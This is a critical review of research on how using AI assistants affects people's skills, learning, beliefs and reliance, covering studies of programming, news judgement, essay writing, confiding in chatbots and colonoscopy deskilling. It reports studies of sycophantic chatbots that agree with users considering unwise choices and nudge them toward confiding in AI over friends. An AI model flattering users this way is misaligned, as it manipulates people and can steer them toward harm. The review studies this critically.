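The effects for the logic puzzles, Othello and the more educated Argentinians could all be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes averaged their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found an overall gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many of those experiments tested AI set up to teach, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of using an ordinary chatbot to get a job done.

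In several of these experiments, the researchers made sure the AI was right by giving GPT-5 the solutions, the Othello chatbot the best moves and the puzzle helper the correct positions. The results therefore concern the harm from handing work over rather than from following wrong advice. A person could do well on all of these tests and still accept a chatbot's mistakes whenever it was available.

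### How people used the assistant

In most of these studies, people who asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than people who used it to understand the problem. In Liu's Experiment 2, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly for direct answers. They solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

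Participants were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so these results do not establish that asking for hints protects people. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested or in more of a hurry, and would then have done worse on the test anyway. The remaining 12%, who had the AI but said they did not use it, show how much such differences can matter. They solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Both groups had worked without AI, so the 12-point difference probably reflects what kind of people declined the help. The groups had scored similarly on three easy problems at the start, but such a short, easy test cannot detect differences in determination or in skill at harder problems.

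The same problem affects the other studies, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out in comparing several of them. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six styles of use. In three styles, people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and the average quiz score for each style was between 65% and 86%. In the other three, people left most of the coding or debugging to the chatbot, and the averages were between 24% and 39%. The differences are large, but only 26 people had the chatbot, so each style describes a handful of people.

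Among the Argentinians who got a lot of help from the chatbot, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations above a comparison group on the questions afterwards, against 0.07 for those who finished quickly. The two groups had done equally well while the chatbot was on. Othello players who often asked for the best move also did better with the chatbot and worse without it. Players who explained their own thinking to the chatbot did better afterwards, even after Siyan and colleagues adjusted for how good their first move was before the chatbot was available. Those who did so in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs than people who had never had the chatbot.

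How often people ask for help may matter less than how much they think before asking. In the logic puzzles, the share of time people spent thinking before asking predicted how much they improved, though this relationship was only just clear. The number of requests did not predict improvement.

One result fits the pattern less well. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had the AI write for them still did better than the control group on the immediate test, by about 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for students who used the AI to explain things. The students who handed over the essay learned some facts and remembered them for at least a few minutes.

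The same finding recurs across such different tasks that the style of use probably has some effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign the style at random. Bastani and colleagues came closest by giving some students a chatbot that withheld answers, and those students avoided the harm. Siyan and colleagues varied the wording of messages while keeping the situation the same, and found that the chatbot answered direct requests more directly. This result doesn't show what people learn from those answers.

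### Rival explanations for a drop

People may do worse after losing an assistant because it has weakened their skill, but they may instead have missed practice, made less effort, been annoyed at losing the tool or been confused by a change on the screen. These explanations predict different results, so the experiments can narrow them down.

A change on the screen is the easiest explanation to rule out. In Liu's Experiment 1, only the AI group saw part of the display disappear before the test. In Experiment 2, the control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared at the same moment. In Experiment 3, the control group lost a panel of reading tips. The AI groups still did worse, so the altered layout cannot be the whole cause. It also cannot explain the programmers' results, because everyone moved from the coding task to a separate quiz.

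Frustration is harder to rule out as an explanation. Losing a chatbot that answers everything could irritate people more than losing a panel of solutions they have already seen, and Liu and colleagues did not measure mood. The best evidence against frustration comes from the study in Turkey. Students with GPT Tutor lost a tool that had raised their practice grades even more than GPT Base had, yet they did as well on the exam as students who had lost nothing. The Othello players also lost a helpful chatbot and showed no clear drop in performance. Neither comparison is perfect, because people may miss a tool that gives hints less than one that does all the work. But losing a useful assistant is evidently not enough by itself to lower performance.

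Lower effort probably explains part of the drop in Liu's experiments. People could skip problems without penalty, and in two of the three experiments those who had used AI skipped significantly more often. The researchers suggest that an assistant that finishes each problem in seconds makes unaided work feel slow. They also suggest that people who never work alone do not find out what they can do.

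Skipped problems counted as wrong, so skipping explains some of the gap in solve rates, but not all of it. Even if people in the AI groups would have solved every extra problem they skipped, they would still have trailed the control groups by about 8, 3 and 6 percentage points. Some of that remaining gap may also reflect lower effort, because people can give up by typing a careless answer. Researchers would need tests designed to separate effort from ability.

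Paying people for good unaided work may remove the loss of effort that Liu found. In Argentina and at the American college, where better answers earned more money or more lottery tickets, people who had used AI did not do worse on unaided work. In the logic puzzles, which also paid for correct answers, people who had been given cheap help took longer per puzzle afterwards and were just as accurate. People who had stopped trying would more likely have been quick and wrong. These experiments differ from Liu's in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

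Missed practice is the explanation that fits the widest range of results. The programmers in the control group ran into and fixed more errors, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned the library. In Turkey, students scored lower on the exam after using the chatbot that gave answers, but not after using the one that gave hints and left them to do the work. Everyone improved at the logic puzzles, but people with cheap help improved less. Missed practice also explains why students gained when AI wrote their essays, since the test did not depend on practice at writing.

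None of these experiments shows that anyone lost a skill. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. In Experiment 2, the solve rate of people who asked GPT-5 for answers fell by 11 percentage points between the first problems and the last, but the last problems appear to have been harder. The first problems took one step each, while two of the three last ones took two or three. The control group's solve rate also hardly changed, even though its members had just practised 11 problems without AI. If the last problems were harder, the control group must have improved to keep its solve rate level, and the people who asked for answers may only have failed to improve.

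People who have missed practice can make it up, and a trainee might need only a few hours a week with the program switched off. These results also apply mainly to people who are still learning. A physician who has read tracings for 20 years would learn little from reading 12 more, and so would miss almost nothing by letting a program read them. The danger for such a physician is deskilling, which a single session is too short to produce.

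## Studies that follow people for days, weeks or months

People call a study "long-term" either because participants use the system for a long time or because they are tested long after they stop, but only the second kind of study can show whether an effect lasts. Suppose physicians use an ECG program every day for four weeks, then read tracings alone ten minutes after it is switched off. Their scores measure carry-over, the effect of a month's use on the next few readings, but not whether that effect lasts until the following week.

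At the end of these studies, some researchers test how well people work without the machine, some ask what people believe, and others ask how readily people would use the machine again.

### Judging news without the chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who discuss news with a chatbot learn to judge it themselves. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom for three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people saw four news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether they were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and a web search to argue for the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. Of the 105 people, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing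 attention checks, which left 67.

Each session included two unaided tests, one before people used the chatbot and one a few minutes after. At weeks 2 and 4, the first test came two weeks after people had last used the chatbot in the study.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, against the same items just before | +21.3 points on average |
| Alone, minutes after the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |
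| Alone, at the start of the session, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

Rani and colleagues warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but the 15.3-point drop they emphasise comes from the test that people took minutes after using the chatbot. The test at the start of the session is better evidence of lasting change. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, which is compatible with a sizeable loss or none but leaves little room for improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the dialogues built no lasting skill than that they did harm.

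Even the claim about skill is uncertain, because no group did the same tasks without the chatbot. People may have become bored by the third session. The 49 items were also split among the three sessions, and the last set may have been harder. Either alone could have caused a decline or hidden a small gain.

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy after using the chatbot was on fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more willing to call items real, they should have done better on the real ones, so their sensitivity (in signal detection terms, their ability to tell real from fake) fell. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had stopped scrutinising suspicious claims because they trusted the AI to do it, or that the conversations had tired them. They also see signs of recovery between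 sessions, because scores at the start of a session fell less than scores after using the chatbot.

The researchers asked everyone whether the AI had taught them to tell true from false. Of the 67 participants, 18 went from doubting this at the start to being confident of it at the end, although the group as a whole had not improved. One had come to think that a story found on only one website was probably false. The sorting of these answers is rough, however, since the paper quotes the same remarks by one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

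People whose chatbot often asked guiding questions were better at spotting fake items alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The questions may have helped, which would fit the earlier finding that hints do less harm than answers. But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy at the start of sessions, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good judges.

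### What students remembered after 45 days

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) combined random assignment with a long delay before testing. The experiment began with 120 business students at a Brazilian university, who had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half were told to use no AI tools. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% right, and the others got 68.5%. The difference is 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

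Only 85 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. Barcaui takes the similar numbers as a sign that dropout did not favour either group, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of students. For instance, weaker students might have left one group and busier students the other.

The ChatGPT group also reported studying less, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so shorter study time might explain about two-fifths of it. The adjustment is imperfect because students who study longer tend to differ in other ways, such as interest in the subject.

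Study time may also explain why Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more with AI, even a week later. Their sessions had a fixed length, so students could use the time AI saved on writing to read, while Barcaui's students could stop as soon as the presentation was ready. An assistant that saves time probably helps people learn a subject only if they spend the saved time on that subject.

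Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the experiment cannot show this because the students took no test when they finished studying. The paper's forgetting curves are based on the assumption that everybody knew 100% at the start. Suppose the students who worked without AI had known 90% of the answers at first and the ChatGPT group 79%. Both groups would then have lost 21.5 points in 45 days, and the whole difference would have arisen during the two weeks of preparation. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because students who learned less need more study at the beginning, while those who forget faster need reminders later.

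Some details of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI, and if some of its students used it, the true effect could be larger. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so many questions may have been about material that a student had met only in classmates' presentations. It is less clear how ChatGPT would have affected learning of that material.

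### Essays over four months

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated study of essay writing, covered a longer period, four months, with fewer people. It asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. As they wrote, electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

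In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, meaning that activity at different electrodes was least closely related. Its members felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had written minutes before. When former ChatGPT users wrote alone in the fourth session, they had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta brainwave bands. Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for the harm they think builds up this way.

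Only the fourth session could reveal a lasting effect, because until then people still had their tools. The former ChatGPT users should have been compared with people writing their fourth essay in a row without tools, but everyone who returned from the group without tools switched to ChatGPT. People in the fourth session also wrote about topics they had already covered. In their comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that familiarity with a topic could change both brain activity and behaviour. They suggest adding people who keep the same tool and write about a familiar topic.

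They also calculate that the study would have needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers settle for an 80% chance, which takes fewer people, but 18 people split between two conditions are still far too few for a precise estimate by any usual standard.

The EEG results have further problems. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and Stanković and colleagues could not establish how Kosmyna's team had corrected for false positives. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives even if the groups did not differ. In the paper, a "significant connection" is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how active anyone's brain was. By the same count, the ChatGPT group had more connections in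 the beta band than the group without tools. Weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a different way of working, not only less thought.

The results on quoting are easier to interpret, but cognitive debt isn't needed to explain them, since people naturally find it harder to repeat sentences they didn't write. The search engine group quoted their essays about as accurately as the group without tools, which does not fit well with the idea that the harm rises with the amount of help. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. According to its results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but its discussion section gives the reverse.

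On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers call their conclusions preliminary and note that they recruited participants from a few large universities close to one another. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says the study does not show whether habitual chatbot use reshapes thinking in the long term.

### Beliefs that change and stay changed

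Conversations with AI appear to have more durable effects on beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot then argued against their reasons. Rani and colleagues, who adapted the chatbot's instructions for their own study, report a durable 22% fall in belief in the theories.

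They also summarise later work on why the conversations succeeded. The chatbot changed people's minds when it offered facts that contradicted the reasons for their beliefs and another explanation of the events. When researchers told it to persuade people without counterevidence, the effect disappeared. If people had simply been deferring to the AI, it should have persuaded them either way.

A lasting change of belief need not mean weaker judgement. Someone might think the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. A chatbot explains that a rod along the top held the flag out and that the astronauts were moving the pole. Months later, the person still believes the landings happened. The chatbot influenced the belief, but the person holds it for a reason they can state, check and give up if it turns out to be false. In Kelman's terms, this is internalization.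 A person who remembers only that "the AI said so" has also changed their mind for months, but without a reason they can check, they are less likely to notice if the AI was wrong.

A follow-up cannot distinguish these two people if it only measures how strongly they believe something. Researchers could ask them for their reasons, or offer good evidence against the new belief and see whether they respond to it. As with ECG diagnoses, researchers also need cases where the AI is wrong, though a chatbot that invents convincing facts could mislead even people who weigh evidence.

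The news experiment shows why these cases matter. The researchers had first removed every news item that the system misclassified, so the chatbot was meant to argue for the truth each time. People changed their first judgement in 81% of conversations when it was wrong, and kept it in almost 99% when it was right. Someone who agreed with everything the chatbot said would have done even better, so these figures don't show that people judged its advice well.

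The same experiment also suggests that correcting people's beliefs doesn't always improve their skills. The chatbot corrected people's views of particular news items, but they got no better at judging later ones.

### Turning to AI for personal advice

Other long studies test for a habit of deferring by measuring whether people become more willing to consult the machine. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which someone was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing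 to help a friend, so that agreement could do harm.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to friends and family. Most still leaned toward friends and family, but the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference is small, at 0.19 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with the sycophantic chatbot would lean further toward AI than a randomly chosen person with the neutral one about 55% of the time.

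Dropout was low for a study of this length. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and 90% of those without one completed both surveys. But the group without a chatbot did not answer the weekly questions, so those answers can't show whether three weeks with any chatbot made people more willing to consult one. The 0.37 points measure only what agreement added to the effect of ordinary chatbot use.

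People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite other research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme, so it is too early to conclude that such chatbots don't affect judgement. In this study, the clearer effect was on where people wanted to take their problems. The study did not follow participants after the conversations ended.

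Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a larger change from a 28-day experiment they ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants chose whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both AI and humans.

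| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change in choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | −5.6 points |

All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so daily use alone did not make people want to confide in it. The content of the conversations seems to matter. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end of the study, which fits the results on sycophancy. However, people who already liked confiding in AI may have prompted it to validate them more.

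Dropout makes the comparison between topics less secure. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, Shi and colleagues analysed 981, or 39%. Many of the others had skipped daily tasks or surveys. Among those who remained, the personal group was already 11 points more favourable to AI on day 1 than the non-personal group. With roughly 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. People who disliked discussing private matters with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group, which required it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choice, but the personal group may still have contained more people who were inclined to become more favourable to AI.

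Two shorter experiments by the same team show how easy it is to misread a change in preference. The researchers assigned people to describe an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger in a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again.

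The sample sizes in the paper allow a comparison with what the same people had chosen beforehand. The share choosing AI rose from about 68% to 70% in the AI group and fell from about 62% to 46% in the human group. Most of the difference therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and liked it better than they had expected. The month-long experiment cannot separate such effects because it had no group that talked to people or went without AI.

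The three-week and month-long studies both relied on what people said they would do. The month-long experiment's last survey was on day 28, as the daily conversations ended. It is unknown whether the participants went on to confide more in ChatGPT or less in their friends.

### How trust changes as advice accumulates

Readiness to rely on a machine can also change within a series of decisions. De Jong summarises experiments that Patricia Kahr and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024, in which people made repeated legal decisions with advice from an AI. Their trust kept changing and depended on how accurate the AI was, what kind of explanation it gave and when it made its errors.

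If the timing of errors matters, a single measurement late in a study can mislead. Suppose a physician follows an ECG program in 80% of disagreements for three weeks. In the fourth week the program makes an obvious mistake, and the physician follows it in only 50%. A researcher who measured reliance that week would think the physician was becoming less deferential, while one who measured it a week earlier would have called the deference stable. Reliance might return to 80% a month later. Researchers would need several measurements and a record of recent errors to tell a lasting drop from a temporary one.

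De Jong also describes research by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, who tracked chess players over time. Some players improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they used it. Because the players chose how to use the feedback, those who improved may have been more determined to begin with.

### Decay, accumulation and novelty

To tell whether an effect fades after people stop using the machine, researchers have to test them at least twice after the last use, or test different people after different delays, as Huang and colleagues did with ratings of faces. None of the AI studies described here tested people repeatedly after use had stopped. In the news experiment, the drop was smaller at the start of sessions, which hints that some of the effect wears off within two weeks. But fatigue could also explain this, since it would wear off too.

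The evidence is mixed on whether effects accumulate, growing as use continues, as Liu and colleagues feared the loss of persistence might. In the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot's advantage as a source of advice appeared early and remained without clearly growing. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. In the news experiment, unaided accuracy just after using the chatbot fell further with each session. This could be accumulation, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so growing boredom could also explain the decline.

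Novelty can distort a study in either direction, because people may start out enthusiastic about a new tool and lose interest, or start out wary and relax. Chatbots were not new to most of these participants. In the month-long experiment, 47% already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and 62% of Barcaui's students used such tools frequently. But discussing personal problems with a chatbot on a schedule, for pay, was probably new to many. The neutral and sycophantic chatbots were equally new, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference between them. Novelty could explain part of the rise from 25.4% to 31.9% among everyone in the month-long experiment, because that rise was measured only by comparing people with their earlier selves.

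Few of the studies combined an unaided test, a delay and a suitable comparison group.

| Study | People in the final analysis | Unaided test after a delay | Comparable group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 85 of 120 | Yes, after 45 days | Yes |
| Rani and colleagues | 67 of 105 | Yes, after two weeks | No |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 18 of 54 in the fourth session | Yes, in the fourth session | No |
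| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 of 1,400 | No | For some measures |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 of 2,539 | No | No |

The largest studies surveyed preferences, and the studies that tested ability were small. Only Barcaui's experiment had all three features, but its test measured how much students remembered about a subject, not whether they would accept a machine's mistake. None of the five studies deliberately gave people wrong answers and then checked, after a delay, whether people repeated those answers on their own.

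## Records from clinics, workplaces and online platforms

Few experienced professionals will give up months of their time for an experiment, but hospitals, employers and websites already keep records of such people doing real work over long periods, often with patients' health or college places at stake. However, who uses automated advice, and when, is rarely random. People who use it may differ from those who don't, and other conditions may change around the time it is introduced. When such differences produce part of the apparent effect, researchers call this confounding.

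Records also often don't show how people perform unaided, because people rarely work without a tool once their employer has bought it. Four Polish clinics were an exception, since their AI system was switched off on some days.

### Polish colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

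In late 2021, the four clinics installed a system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were in a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after installation, when doctors were still getting used to it.

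| | Before AI | After, on AI-off days | After, on AI-on days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Unlike the programmers who had never used Trio, the 19 doctors were already skilled at the task. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

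Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for the patients' sex, age group and symptoms, and for differences between doctors. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89). That drop would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%, so the adjustment changed the result little.

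The drop may have involved mostly less dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before they started using the AI and 0.063 afterward. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm to patients.

### Patients, workload and chance

A change of staff cannot explain the drop, because Budzyń and colleagues included only doctors who worked in both periods. A change of patients could explain some of it. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment divided patients only at age 60, so it may have missed smaller differences in age. Age is unlikely to account for most of the drop, though, because even a fall of five percentage points in the share of patients aged 60 or over would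 have lowered the detection rate by only about one point. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase, rather than the AI, might explain the result. Doctors in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

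In randomised trials, AI typically raises the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, yet in these clinics the rate was lower with AI (25.3%) than it had been without it a few months earlier (28.4%). This suggests that something, such as a heavier workload, lowered detection on days both with and without AI. The evidence is weak because the difference could be due to chance. Lost skill could also lower detection on days with AI, since the system can mark only what the doctor's camera shows. A doctor who had become less careful about looking behind folds in the bowel would miss growths with or without AI.

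Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell the most, by 12.1 and 8.4 points. But regression alone should have raised the rates at the other two clinics, and those fell too. Regression therefore better explains why the drops differed in size than why rates fell overall.

The drop was also uneven among doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop. If AI makes doctors in general less attentive, one would expect a more even drop, although the groups are small.

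Some critics accept the drop but question whether it is harmful. In a letter with the same main title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend scheduled practice without the AI.

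Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They repeated the original paper's warning that, if it is, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, which may have made them worse on the patients they examined without it. In the Polish clinics, AI seems to add 2.9 points compared with AI-off days, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the system arrived.

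### After the AI was taken away

Sánchez searched for studies of whether doctors lose skill after using AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. Randomised trials had not filled this gap, at least for trainees, because every trial covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* measured detection while the AI was on, as the review notes.

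The Polish study measured unaided work on days that fell between days with AI, so it cannot show how long a loss lasts after people stop using the system. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did remove the system. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

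| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found polyps more often with AI, but their rate after it was removed, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. Experienced doctors showed no clear change in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that doctors neither gained nor lost skill, and suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. Colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average four to six months after those in the AI phase, so their study is a better test of lasting change than the Polish one.

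The results do not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they gave it little attention, they would be unlikely to lose skill. The measure may also obscure a loss, because it ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths.

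For the less experienced doctors, a flat rate could hide learning they missed. The average date of their colonoscopies was about 17 months later in the last phase than in the first, and one would expect doctors at this stage to improve with practice. Without a similar group that never had AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without it. Some also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, as few as 14.

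*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, also found no decline in unaided detection. It followed one centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Doctors who had good detection rates at the start seem to have improved. As in Poland, doctors switched between working with and without AI, so switching does not always lower unaided detection. But three years is long enough for doctors' growing experience to conceal a loss.

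This study also shows how hard it is to remove confounding. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers point out that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would hardly affect whether doctors saw them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways that the matching did not capture. If so, similar differences could also have affected the adenoma rates.

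### A nurse who learned to predict a model

People can also change how they work after seeing a machine's output, even if the machine never advises them. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard reads ultrasound scans of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney sometimes caused by an obstruction that needs surgery. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how serious each case was. The hospital was running the model as a silent trial, meaning that it processed real patients' data but its predictions did not guide their care.

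Over time, Rickard found she could anticipate how the model would classify a scan. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58% over three years. Jethro Kwong and colleagues, who reported the case in *NEJM AI* in 2024, call the change "induced belief revision". They say clinicians may develop new intuitions from collecting and labelling the data for a model, or from repeatedly seeing the data alongside the model's predictions.

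If the model caused the change, Rickard would have been applying something she had learned rather than momentarily deferring, because she had no recommendation in front of her. But SickKids goes too far in calling the improvement a direct result of exposure to the model. Rickard was treating up to 100 children a month, and three years of that could have changed her judgement without the model. She may also have been more reluctant to order invasive scans because she was working on a project meant to reduce them. The hospital reports no other changes to her practice, but there was no similar clinician who had never seen the model to compare her with.

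Labelling the data could have had the same effect as seeing the model's predictions. A clinician who records the same features of hundreds of kidneys gets practice at noticing them, which would help even without the model. Researchers could separate these effects by having some clinicians label scans without seeing predictions.

The version of the model a clinician learned from would also matter. *The silent trial*, an account of testing a model for the same condition, reports that the model's score initially fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on new patients. A score of 1 means that the model always ranks an obstructed kidney as more likely to be obstructed than a healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance, so a clinician who absorbed the early version's predictions would have learned nothing useful. After the researchers corrected problems such as a change in image format, the score rose to between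 0.85 and 0.91.

Fewer invasive scans are an improvement only if clinicians don't miss obstructions as a result. A lower referral rate cannot show this. Researchers would have to follow the children who did not have the scan and count how many later needed surgery.

### Word problems, graphs and supervision

The largest set of records comes from ALEKS, an online platform where students practise mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million pieces of practice work from mid-2015 to mid-2025. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers inferred AI use from differences between two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but they can't easily do this with a graph problem, which requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

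The researchers then compared how the time spent on each kind changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022:

estimated effect = change in time on word problems − change in time on graph problems

Suppose word problems and graph problems each take students ten minutes. If a redesign of the website cuts both to nine, the estimated effect is zero. If word problems drop to seven minutes and graph problems stay at ten, something has affected word problems alone. Economists call this comparison difference in differences. Rismanchian and colleagues used the logarithm of time, which expresses the effect as a percentage, and assumed that the effect grew steadily as more students started using AI.

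| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, over 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Older students probably have more freedom to use chatbots, so the pattern across ages fits an effect of AI. Time spent on graph problems stayed about the same.

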